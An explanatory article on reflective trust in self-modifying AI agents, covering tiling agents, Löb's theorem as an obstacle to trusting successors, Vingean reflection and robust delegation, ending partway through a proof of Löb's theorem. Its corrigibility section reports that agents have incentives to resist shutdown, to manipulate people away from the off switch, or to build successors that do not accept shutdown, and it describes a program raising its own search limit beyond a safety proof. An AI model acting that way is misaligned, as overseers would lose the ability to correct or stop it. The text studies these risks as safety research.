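# Reflective trust in self-modifying agents, and why self-modification may be unsafe without a theory of it

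## Agents that change their own code

Reflective trust is an agent's justified reliance on its own reasoning, including future reasoning that it cannot predict. Researchers in theoretical AI safety study it in idealised reasoners, using logic and decision theory. It matters most for self-modifying agents, meaning systems that can rewrite their own code or build a more capable system to carry on their work.

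Researchers do not yet fully know what would justify a self-modifying agent in relying on a successor whose thoughts it cannot follow in advance. Logicians and computer scientists have found partial answers for simplified agents, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still presents its answers as sketches. If people build self-modifying systems while the question is open, those systems may change themselves on grounds that nobody has examined. Some researchers argue that this would probably be unsafe.

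### Agents, goals and successors

In AI research, an agent is any system that perceives and acts in some environment, as *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* words it. The theory of self-modification needs a narrower definition, in which an agent is a system that chooses its actions by their expected effect on a goal. A goal is whatever state of the world the choices aim at, such as checkmate for a chess program or a finished road for a builder. Calling this a goal does not imply that the machine has feelings.

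*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, treats self-modification as a way of building another agent. Suppose a builder wants a road to exist. He could make another creature that wants the same road and can build it, or he could attach stronger arms to his own body. Attaching the arms amounts to making a creature with his goal and stronger arms, then letting it take his place. This literature therefore uses "successor" both for the agent that results when an agent changes its own code and for a new agent that it builds to pursue its goal.

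These are treated as one kind of decision because the road depends on what the resulting agent does, whether that agent occupies the old body or a new one. An agent whose design ignores this can have odd preferences. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-rewriting program, acts by some mediocre initial method while it searches for proofs. It replaces its entire source code once it finds a proof that doing so would bring better results than keeping it. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a forum post that followed a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2011, noticed that this test governs only the machine's self-improvement module. The machine might therefore be willing to turn into a certain agent but unwilling to hand over to that same agent by any other route.

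Another participant in that discussion doubted that an agent needs to modify the whole of itself. He proposed splitting it into an outer program that acts in the world and an inner program that never changes. The inner program searches for proofs that some other outer program would do better, and installs that program when it finds a proof. It would never have to verify a new version of itself, and the agent would keep most of the gain in speed because the outer program could modify itself freely.

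As its proposer recognized, the proposal treats programs as if they were outside the world they act on, whereas a real outer program could damage or alter the hardware that runs the inner one. One respondent suggested that any fix would force the inner program to reason about itself after all. The exchange did not settle whether the split is worthwhile, but it suggests that the problem of successors remains in another form when one part of an agent is kept fixed.

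Only some of what is called self-improvement produces a successor in this sense. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) distinguishes several uses of the term. Some systems revise a draft answer before giving it, which leaves the system unchanged. Others train on data they generated, rewrite their own code, or conduct AI research without supervision. Training and rewriting both produce a changed agent, and a research system may build a new one.

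Even an agent that never changes its own code depends on its later self. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know what it will think, because then it would not need the extra minute, but it would not keep thinking if it expected its later self to try to lose.

### Theories and proofs

Most of the early work on successors models the agent as a machine that acts only when it has proved that the action is good. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a paper on the subject, concedes that real agents are unlikely to behave like that. Proofs are attractive because a single proof can cover more cases than anyone could check. A schoolchild can prove that n + 0 = n for every number n without trying every number. An agent might likewise prove that every action its successor could take will be safe, without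 knowing which one the successor will choose.

A theory, in the logician's sense, is a set of axioms together with rules for drawing conclusions from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Two of its axioms define addition. If S means "the number after", so that S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2, they read

x + 0 = x

x + Sy = S(x + y).

A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. For example, the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S0 + S0. The second axiom turns this into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns that into SS0, which is 2. Logicians say a theory proves a statement when such a proof exists, whether or not anyone has written it down.

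A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For Peano arithmetic, this is equivalent to having no proof of 0 = 1, because any contradiction would let it prove every statement.

A theory is sound if every statement it proves is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. A theory whose only axiom is "some number is larger than all the others" is consistent, since the axiom holds for the numbers from 0 to 9, but it is unsound as a theory of all the whole numbers, because they have no largest member. An agent that reasoned in a consistent but unsound theory could prove that a bridge will hold when it will not, and never reach a contradiction that revealed the error. Peano arithmetic is sound as a theory of the whole numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes.

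To reason about its own proofs, or its successor's, an agent needs a way to express "there is a proof of this statement" inside the theory. Arithmetic can express this because we can code its symbols as numbers. If we code 0 as 1, S as 2, + as 3 and = as 4, then S0 + S0 = SS0 becomes the number 213214221. A whole proof becomes a larger number. Checking a proof means mechanically comparing its lines with axioms and rules, so whether one number encodes a correct proof of the statement that another number encodes is a question of arithmetic.

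Logicians abbreviate the result with a box. If φ stands for any statement, □φ means that φ is provable in the theory under discussion, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also takes Peano arithmetic as its example. So □(1 + 1 = 2) is true, because the short proof above exists. The statement ¬□(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not", expresses the consistency of the theory. And soundness becomes a whole family of statements, one for each φ:

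□φ → φ,

where the arrow means "if … then". In words, if φ has a proof, then φ is true. Logicians call such a family a schema, and this one is the soundness schema.

It is easy to confuse φ with □φ, the statement that φ is provable. An agent that has a proof can check its lines and accept the conclusion, but an agent that plans to hand over to a successor doesn't have the proofs the successor will use. It knows at most that the successor will act only after finding a proof that the action is safe, and nobody can foresee the kind or length of that proof. To get from "the successor will have a proof that this is safe" to "this is safe", the agent needs the soundness schema for the successor's theory. If the successor uses the same theory as the agent, the agent needs the schema for its own theory. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory as strong as Peano arithmetic can prove its own soundness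 schema.

### Expected utility

Agents with proofs deal in certainties. The usual account of rational choice under uncertainty relies instead on expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces through someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

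EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where a is the action, the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a.

Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. A dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10, a dry walk carrying it 8, a wet walk under it 6, and a wet walk without it 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, and leaving it at home has one of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the umbrella.

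The same arithmetic applies to a successor. Suppose the road-builder can finish 10 kilometres alone, while a stronger successor would finish 40 if it kept the goal of building the road and none if it didn't. If utility is the length of road built and p is the probability that the successor keeps the goal, handing over has an expected utility of 40p, compared with 10 for working alone. The builder should therefore hand over whenever p is above one quarter.

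The hard part of the formula is p, the probability of each outcome given each action. The textbook agent finds these probabilities by working out what its actions lead to. For a successor cleverer than the agent, that would mean working out what the successor will think of. MIRI's announcement objects that an agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. The paper's abstract argues that expected utility, as commonly used to model rational agents, fails to respect this limit. The objection is that the formula leaves out how a limited reasoner could arrive at the probabilities without first doing the successor's thinking, not that it gives wrong answers once they are known.

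### From the intelligence explosion to the workshops of 2013

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He hoped for this, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

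Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As he worded it, the condition concerns the first machine in the series. It does not cover how that machine could know that the machines it designs, or the ones they design in turn, would be docile too.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage. He thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge also observed that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to minds greater than their own, and they could not say what would happen past that point.

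Vinge had human forecasters in mind. *Vingean Reflection*, the paper by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI's announcement summarises, later considered an artificial agent that cannot predict its own improved version. This problem is more tractable in one way, because the agent, unlike Vinge's forecasters, may have its successor's source code to examine.

Yudkowsky raised a version of the problem on the SL4 mailing list about seven years before making it the main subject of his talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit. According to *AI reflection problem*, he asked in the talk how to build an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself on that basis, without losing some of its capacity for self-modification each time. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, had proposed in the original thread that the agent need only show that the old and new systems prove the same statements. Readers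 in 2011 still disagreed about whether that was enough. One objected that such an agent could copy its theorem prover but not the decision rule that allowed the copying, because the rule depended on assuming its own consistency.

Organised work began the following year, when Yudkowsky and Herreshoff met with Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Mihály Bárász of Google from 11 to 18 November 2012. MIRI (2013) later counted this meeting as its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. The four showed that a careful way of assigning probabilities to statements avoids many of the classical paradoxes of self-reference (a family that includes "this sentence is false"). They suspected that a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem, but had not yet explored it.

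MIRI's second workshop ran from 3 to 24 April 2013. MIRI invited eight more researchers for the first nine days and planned for the original four to continue alone after that. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, participants improved the probabilistic result from November. They also improved Benya Fallenstein's logical method for addressing the Löbian obstacle, the group's name for the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for self-modifying systems.

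Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper was discussed at both meetings before Yudkowsky released an early draft of about 20,000 words. It models self-modification through agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. Further workshops in July and December 2013 returned to the Löbian obstacle.

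## What reflective trust is and what it requires

Researchers have defined reflective trust in two main ways. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff list four requirements that a self-modifying agent's trust in its own reasoning should meet, based on what the agent can conclude about reasoning like its own. In 2025, Demski and colleagues defined trust in terms of the agent's preferences, specifically what it would choose to change. An agent can satisfy either account without satisfying the other.

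### The four requirements

Indefinitely tiling trust means that an agent can approve a successor built on its own pattern, this successor can approve another, and the series never has to end. A road-builder would lack such trust if any assistant he approved had to have a power to approve others one step weaker than his own. If he started with a hundred steps, his line could run for a hundred generations, and the last could not approve anyone. Every hand-over would look sound, but a builder who did not know how many improvements he would need might turn down a useful one to save a step.

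Reflectively coherent quantified belief requires an agent to believe a "for every" statement when it can see that it would be able to prove each instance. For example, if a control panel has one switch for each whole number, and the agent can see that it would be able to prove any given switch harmless, it should believe that every switch is harmless. An agent without this coherence could prove switch 7 harmless, and correctly predict that it could do the same for any other switch, but still not accept the general statement. It could not then approve a successor that was free to press any switch.

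Peano arithmetic has this defect. Because checking a proof is mechanical, the theory can prove that, for every number n, it has a proof of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". But it cannot prove "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", because that would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this strength can do.

Reflective trust in the narrow sense is an agent's trust in conclusions that it has not yet reached. An agent with an hour left of a calculation about a bridge does not yet know the result, but it should already accept that if it concludes that the bridge will hold, then the bridge will hold. Otherwise it would have no reason to finish. This is the soundness schema, □φ → φ, applied to the agent's own reasoning. In the wider sense, the term covers all four requirements.

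Naturalistic trust extends the same confidence to reasoning that takes place elsewhere in the physical world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example is a theorem prover outside the agent that flashes "2 + 2 = 4". If the agent knows that the device correctly derives theorems from axioms the agent accepts, it should be able to conclude from the flash that 2 + 2 = 4. The agent can prove this itself, but the same inference would let it use a theorem whose proof took the device a year. An agent without naturalistic trust could not rely on a calculator, on notes it made yesterday, or on a successor, which is also a physical device that reasons outside the agent that built it.

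For proofs in the agent's own theory, Löb's theorem stands in the way of both naturalistic trust and trust in the narrow sense.

### Trust as having no wish to modify

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into agent-moments, where each agent-moment is the agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, if the trustor does not prefer to modify the trustee when it has the opportunity. Any claim of this kind needs a stated set of possible modifications. For an agent that maximises expected utility, trust relative to a set M of modifications amounts to

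EU(leave the trustee alone) ≥ EU(m) for every m in M.

On Monday evening, the road-builder can change the builder who will wake on Tuesday. He expects 10 metres of road if he changes nothing, 9 if he shortens Tuesday's working day, and 7 if he erases that builder's memory of the route. Relative to those two changes, he trusts Tuesday's builder. Then someone offers him a third change, a steadier grip, which would raise the expected total to 12. He wants to make it, so relative to all three changes he does not trust Tuesday's builder, even though he still expects 10 metres if he changes nothing.

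It sounds odd to count wishing someone a steadier grip as distrust, since ordinarily it isn't. This matters less if the set of modifications includes only the changes someone is worried about. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones relative to modifications that can violate those properties. If the property is "wants the road built", a steadier grip is excluded, because it can't violate that property.

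A property can make an agent safe but fail to tile. The forum post *Why Reflective Stability is Important* describes a program that runs a search limited to 100 rounds. Its designers have proved that the search cannot turn up a malicious program capable of taking over the system, but their proof assumes the limit. More rounds would give better results, so the program has a reason to raise the limit. If it does, the proof no longer applies.

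Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suspect a similar weakness in quantilizers. A quantilizer is an agent that guards against errors in its own scoring by starting from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, discarding all but the top-scoring fraction f, and picking at random from what is left. If the average error across the trusted distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate for the chosen action is at most c/f. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build its successor as a quantilizer, and the bound does not cover a successor that chooses in some other way.

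Designers could forbid the agent to modify itself, but according to the post on reflective stability, the ban would be one more part of the system that could break under pressure. For a related reason, Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, wants safeguards that tile even in a system that is not supposed to change itself. If the system would remove its safeguards given the chance, its builders are in effect working against it and have to keep preventing it from doing so.

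Properties seldom tile in isolation. Any argument that an agent will keep its 100-round limit has to rely on other facts about the agent, such as how it weighs better results against the risk of a takeover. If those facts don't persist too, the argument later fails. Demski and colleagues therefore usually want to study a whole design at once, leaving out details such as the hardware as long as it runs the software faithfully.

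### Four pairings of trustor and trustee

The trustor and trustee can belong to different agents. Demski and colleagues describe four pairings. In the most familiar one, both are AI systems, and trust concerns whether a system will preserve the properties its designers wanted as it changes.

For agents in general, trust becomes a test of rationality. A decision theory, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is in a sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different decision theory. Causal decision theory, which picks the action that will cause the best results, fails this test in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresees that the player will leave behind a second box holding a thousand dollars. The contents are fixed by the time the player chooses, so an agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and usually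 finds the closed one empty. Before the prediction, the same agent would have preferred to turn itself into one that takes only the closed box.

When a human is the trustor and an AI system is the trustee, the question is whether people who built AI systems to a certain design would have reason to wish they had built them differently. Demski and colleagues think this may matter even more than trust between AI systems, because it bears on which properties are worth preserving in the first place. Demski has since taken up a version of this problem. *Abram Demski*, his profile at the research mentoring programme MATS, outlines a model with two reasoners, each of which assigns probabilities to statements it has not had time to settle. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI. Demski wants to know when one should trust the other.

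An AI system can also trust humans, in the sense that it is content to let them make their own decisions, including decisions about the system itself.

### How the two accounts differ

Under the 2025 definition, an agent trusts itself whenever it does not want to change, whatever the reason. A commenter on *Why Reflective Stability is Important* pointed out that an agent might keep a poor decision theory because it used that same theory to conclude, wrongly, that the theory was the best. Such an agent still trusts itself under the definition. The 2013 requirements also allow mistaken trust. A theory that contains a contradiction proves every statement, including its own soundness schema, so an agent that used it could easily vouch for itself. Neither account on its own captures what makes reliance justified.

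The accounts differ on whether an agent that acts only on proofs trusts its successor. Suppose the agent prefers one option to another only when it can prove that the option is better, and it is considering a successor that reasons in the same theory. It cannot prove that the successor's conclusions will be true, and it may also be unable to prove that any available change to the successor would be an improvement. If so, it has no preference for modifying the successor, and it therefore trusts the successor on a literal reading of the 2025 definition but not by the 2013 requirements.

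The two definitions also apply to different cases. Agents often have to rely on things they cannot modify, such as a distant theorem prover or a textbook by someone long dead. Naturalistic trust applies to these directly. The newer definition, which is based on the wish to modify, gives little guidance about them, but it does apply to people and to agents that never prove anything, which Demski counts as an advantage. He wrote in the comments on *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the logical approach, partly because he considers expected-value maximisation a better way to look at how agents behave.

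The 2025 definition is easier to apply to an actual system because it concerns a choice that an observer might see the system make. However, it does not explain why the system makes that choice. Anyone deciding whether to let the system run unsupervised would want that explanation, and the 2013 requirements are an attempt to describe what it would have to contain.

### Delegating to a successor

*Embedded Agency* discusses trust for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. A person playing a video game is outside the game and can treat himself as fixed, but an embedded agent is smaller than its world and made of the same kinds of parts. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such an agent may be too weak to achieve its goals as it is, and that it can address this by making tools, building a successor or just learning.

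They call the resulting problem robust delegation. It is a special case of what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another and may not serve the other's interests. The initial agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides exactly what the successor will be like. But the successor is much more intelligent and has the advantage once it exists.

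Delegation is hard partly because the initial agent may not understand its own goals well enough to write them down, in which case it cannot guarantee that a successor will pursue them. It is also hard because delegation is only worthwhile if the successor has some freedom to learn things the initial agent does not know and to use skills the initial agent lacks. Demski and Garrabrant compare delegation to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that will keep to its purpose.

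Even a well-meaning successor would have difficulty serving its predecessor's goals. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to an adult trying to help a toddler get what the toddler wants. The toddler may be too inconsistent to have any clear goal, or may want something that makes sense only on a mistaken view of the world. By choosing the right questions, the adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. Demski and Garrabrant think malice is only part of the danger, because nobody can yet say exactly what it would mean for a successor *not* to be malicious.

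Like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, they see no deep difference between building a successor and carrying on as oneself, because an embedded agent's future self is part of its environment. Even an agent that only learns will, given long enough, become much more intelligent than it was when it made its early plans, and those plans depend on what the later agent does with them. Similarly, a traveller who plans a driving route to a new city doesn't plan every step she will take there, but trusts her future self to work out the rest.

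### Trust without prediction

An agent could not work out the decisions of a much more intelligent successor in advance. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust its successor without predicting the successor's exact actions. Fallenstein and Soares, in the abstract that MIRI published, urge theorists to use formal models that respect this principle. Demski and colleagues apply it to all their pairings of trustor and trustee. In their version, the trustor has to establish trust by reasoning about the trustee's general properties, because it may be unable to foresee what the trustee will do.

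IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, is the usual example. Its programmers could not have foreseen its moves. If they could have, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. But they knew how the program searched through possible continuations and compared the resulting positions, so they could conclude that it would try to win and would be good at it. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes their belief as abstract but well justified.

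Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess opponent to distinguish predicting an agent's actions from predicting their results. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer therefore assigns the same probabilities to either program's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

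She also responds differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she infers that its search found something she missed, and she expects to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she infers that the random draw produced a bad one, and she expects to win sooner. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out where each game was heading and would not need these inferences. Anyone else's knowledge of a capable agent includes more than the probabilities of its actions.

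The principle has exceptions in very simple settings. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses can predict a perfect player well enough, because there is no room for a more intelligent opponent to do better. In larger settings prediction soon becomes impossible, as a small calculation illustrates. Suppose that a successor will receive 10 bits of input at each of 10 steps, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs at each step, and the number of possible input sequences is

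(2¹⁰)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰.

A computer would need about 40 trillion years to check the successor's responses to every sequence, even at a billion sequences a second. The successor will face only one of these sequences when it runs, and compute ten responses.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that textbook decision theory has difficulty with successors because it assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. For such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing which policy that self will follow. Theorists have also studied agents with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any other computation, including its own. These agents can trust one another because they have complete foresight, but Demski notes in *Seeking Collaborators* that such computation does not seem feasible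 in our universe.

Theories of tiling agents respect the Vingean principle by means of a rule about how to write statements. The agent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for every" and "there is". It may not assert that the successor will press switch 7. It may assert

for every action b, if the successor does b, then □(b leads to the goal).

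The agent can often establish this by reading the successor's code, since it may see there that the successor never acts without first finding a proof. It needs no idea which b the successor will choose. To approve the successor, however, it needs a slightly different statement:

for every action b, if the successor does b, then b leads to the goal.

The only difference is that the box, which stands for provability, is gone. If the agent could list the successor's actions, it might prove separately that each one leads to the goal and never need the soundness schema, but the Vingean principle rules out making such a list.

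### Trustworthiness, stable goals and corrigibility

An agent can trust its future self even when humans have good reason not to trust it. Suppose a road-builder wants to build a road through an inhabited village. He may fully expect his later self to want the same road and to reason well about how to build it, and he would change neither. The villagers, however, have good reason to want him changed. In the terms of Demski and colleagues, the builder's earlier moments trust his later ones, but the humans do not trust the agent. Reflective trust makes this builder more dangerous, because he is less likely to abandon the plan out of doubt about his own judgement.

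Conversely, people may have good grounds, such as a long record of correct work, for trusting a program that cannot establish anything about the soundness of its own reasoning. But if the program can rewrite itself, that record covers only the version they have watched, and they need another reason to trust the next one.

Goal stability, meaning that an agent's goal remains the same over time, is also different from reflective trust. Suppose an agent's program sits on a read-only chip and the agent cannot build anything else. No modifications are open to it, so the set M in the definition is empty. With no member of M to violate the inequality, the agent counts as trusting its later self. Its goal will last as long as the chip does. But the same agent might rewrite itself at once if someone gave it the tools, and its owners cannot infer from its trust relative to the empty set what it would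 do with them. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses the term "reflectively stable" for an agent that wants to think in the way it already thinks. The agent on the chip will go on thinking in the same way whether or not it wants to.

An agent can also keep its goal while distrusting how it pursues that goal. The player in Newcomb's problem who wants to stop following causal decision theory still wants money, and that is why they want to change. An agent that trusts its reasoning may still lose its goal through a hardware fault, because trust concerns only what the agent would choose.

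A corrigible agent allows other people to modify it or switch it off, and may even help them. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents have an incentive to resist, because being altered or switched off may prevent them from pursuing their present goals. The road-builder's self-trust gives him no reason to accept correction. If he is sure that his later self will build the road he wants, he will see the villagers' attempts to change him as obstacles.

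Demski and colleagues express corrigibility as trust that an AI system places in people. When someone decides whether to shut the system down, the system should have no preference for interfering, whether by preventing shutdown, encouraging it or manipulating the person. The stated set of modifications has to include persuasion, because a system that cannot touch its off switch might still be able to talk people out of using it. An agent can trust both people and itself if its design includes the willingness to be corrected. That willingness may not tile, because a system that lets people switch it off might still build a successor that does not.

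Reflective trust differs from accepting the results of one's reasoning one by one. An agent might correctly check every line of each proof it sees and then accept the conclusion. For each φ it has accepted, it will also agree that □φ → φ, since it already believes φ. But it may still not endorse the general rule that whatever has a proof is true. This gap appears only when the agent has to decide whether to rely on a successor's proofs, which it has not seen.

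## Why an agent cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied how an agent could rely on its successor's proofs, using an agent simple enough for a reader to follow all of its reasoning. The agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and it cannot prove that it is safe to build a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This follows from a theorem of logic, so more computing time would not help.

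### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let A1 be the parent agent and A0 a successor that it might build. Both reason in a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic with some extra axioms about the agent's surroundings. A1 has a goal, G. It also has a harmless default, written ∅, which is what happens if it leaves things alone. A1 performs an action a only when it has found a proof in T that

a → (G or ∅).

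In words, the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing that matters. If A1 finds no such proof, it does nothing.

Suppose, for example, that A1 controls two registers that each hold a number. A1 earns 20 dollars if the registers end up holding two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, earns nothing if they stay untouched, and loses 1,000 dollars if they end up holding any other pair. The numbers 2 and 6 meet both conditions, and T can prove it, so A1 may write them. The numbers 3 and 5 have the right sum, but their product is 15. As long as T is consistent, A1 will never find a proof in favour of writing them, so it never will.

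If a pair has probability p of being right, an agent that writes it has an expected payoff of 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This is positive only if p is above 1,000/1,020, or about 98%, so caution is sensible.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained that he modelled self-modification with proofs to avoid a separate risk of catastrophe at each modification, because such risks accumulate. If each of 100 modifications carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Tests that measure average performance on sample problems can easily miss a 1% risk. With proofs, the risk lies in the axioms, because if they are true, so is everything that follows from them, however many steps the agent takes.

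Yudkowsky did not claim that a realistic AI would work like A1. He acknowledged that first-order logic, the logic of Peano arithmetic, represents most of the world badly. It represents computer chips better, because engineers design them to behave almost deterministically. He compared the exercise to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Doing so would not produce Deep Blue, but someone who could not do it would be confused about chess.

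### Approving a successor

Suppose A1 considers leaving the registers to A0, which follows the same rule of action and also uses T. Building A0 is an action, so A1 needs a proof that building A0 leads to G or ∅.

A1 can read A0's code and establish two facts from it. If A0 does nothing, the registers stay untouched, which is the default. And A0 never writes a pair of numbers without first proving that the pair is right. For all numbers x and y,

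if A0 writes x and y, then □(x + y = 8 and x × y = 12).

To finish the argument, A1 has to remove the box. It needs to know that, for all x and y,

□(x + y = 8 and x × y = 12) → (x + y = 8 and x × y = 12).

This is the soundness schema, applied to statements about the registers. A1 could use it to conclude that whatever A0 writes will be right, and so approve A0 without predicting the numbers.

The problem arises with wrong pairs, such as 1 and 1. A1 can easily work out that 1 + 1 is not 8, but to be sure that A0 will not write 1 and 1, A1 must also rule out A0 finding a proof that 1 + 1 = 8. Such a proof exists only if T is inconsistent, so A1 has to prove that T is consistent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the 2013 argument in this form. A successor with an inconsistent theory could prove that any action leads to the goal, so a parent that cannot rule out inconsistency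 cannot rule out any action by its successor.

In this small example, A1 could avoid the problem by building a successor that adds and multiplies the two numbers before writing them, since A1 could prove that such a program writes only correct pairs. This also helps explain why AIs face this difficulty and pocket calculators don't, which a commenter asked under Yudkowsky's post. A calculator runs a fixed procedure, and an engineer can prove directly that the procedure gives the right answer. A0 acts because it has found a proof, and for many goals it has nothing else to go on. For example, no quick calculation can settle whether a bridge will stand for a century under every load it might have to carry.

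The difficulty also arises without A1's strict rule of action. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that weighs expected utilities. Its fallback policy gives a default action for each observation it might make. A clever component that the agent does not fully trust, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. A simple verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise.

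Such an agent might consider a successor of the same design. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, sets out what it would have to prove:

- The successor either follows its own fallback policy or acts on a proof that it has checked.
- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the parent's.
- The successor's theory is sound.
- The parent's action really will install the successor.

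Soares can relax the demand that installation be certain. The parent can include possible interference from cosmic rays or rival agents when it calculates expected utility, and still approve the successor if the total is high enough. He also describes Botworld, a simulated grid of robots in which some agents could establish what they need to know about their surroundings. Only the demand for soundness is logically impossible to meet when parent and successor share a theory.

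### Löb's theorem

Many of MIRI's papers cite a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI's 2015 introduction to the theorem explains that they do so because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe, as an agent does when it reasons about its successor.

Löb was answering a question from another logician, Leon Henkin, as Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, recounts. Kurt Gödel had constructed a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. Löb's answer applies to every theory T that is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and to every statement φ:

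if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The answer to Henkin's question follows as a special case. If H is equivalent to □H, then T proves □H → H, so by the theorem T proves H.

The result is surprising because □φ → φ seems safe to assume. Mathematicians who do not know whether a conjecture about the whole numbers is true would still agree that if Peano arithmetic proves it, then it is true, since they accept the axioms. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove this conditional unless it also proves the conjecture.

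An agent that reasons in the language of arithmetic cannot replace the separate statements with the single sentence "everything I can prove is true", because it cannot write that sentence down. This follows from a result of Alfred Tarski, which *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) presents alongside Löb's theorem. Tarski showed that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. Soundness must therefore be stated as a schema, with a separate instance for each φ, and Löb's theorem applies to every instance.

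### The proof, line by line

The proof uses three facts about the box. The first, the checking rule, is that if T proves a statement, then T also proves that the statement is provable. This holds because checking a finished proof is a mechanical calculation that T can carry out. The second, the chaining rule, is that T can join proofs together, so it can derive □φ → □ψ from □(φ → ψ). The third, the inner checking rule, is that T can prove that it obeys the checking rule, which gives □φ → □□φ.

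The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself:

L ↔ (□L → φ),

where ↔ means that each side implies the other. Suppose that φ is "Santa Claus exists". L then reads, "If this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists." Arithmetic has no symbol for Santa Claus, but any false statement about numbers would do the same job.

L can refer to itself by code number, without using the word "this". Every formula has a code number, and some formulas have a blank, x, where a number can be written. If such a formula has code number n, let s(n) be the code number of the sentence produced by writing n into its blank. Let k be the code number of the formula "if sentence number s(x) is provable, then φ". Writing k into its blank gives the sentence "if sentence number s(k) is provable, then φ". This sentence is L, and by the definition of s, its code number is s(k).

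Every line in the following table is a statement that T proves, on the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Checking rule, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Chaining rule, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Chaining rule, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Inner checking rule |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
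| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 and the construction of L |
| 10 | □L | Checking rule, from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 describe what would happen if someone had a proof of L. They would have a proof that if L is provable, Santa Claus exists. By checking that proof, they could also prove that L is provable. Combining the two would prove that Santa Claus exists. This is harmless so far, since nobody has produced a proof of L.

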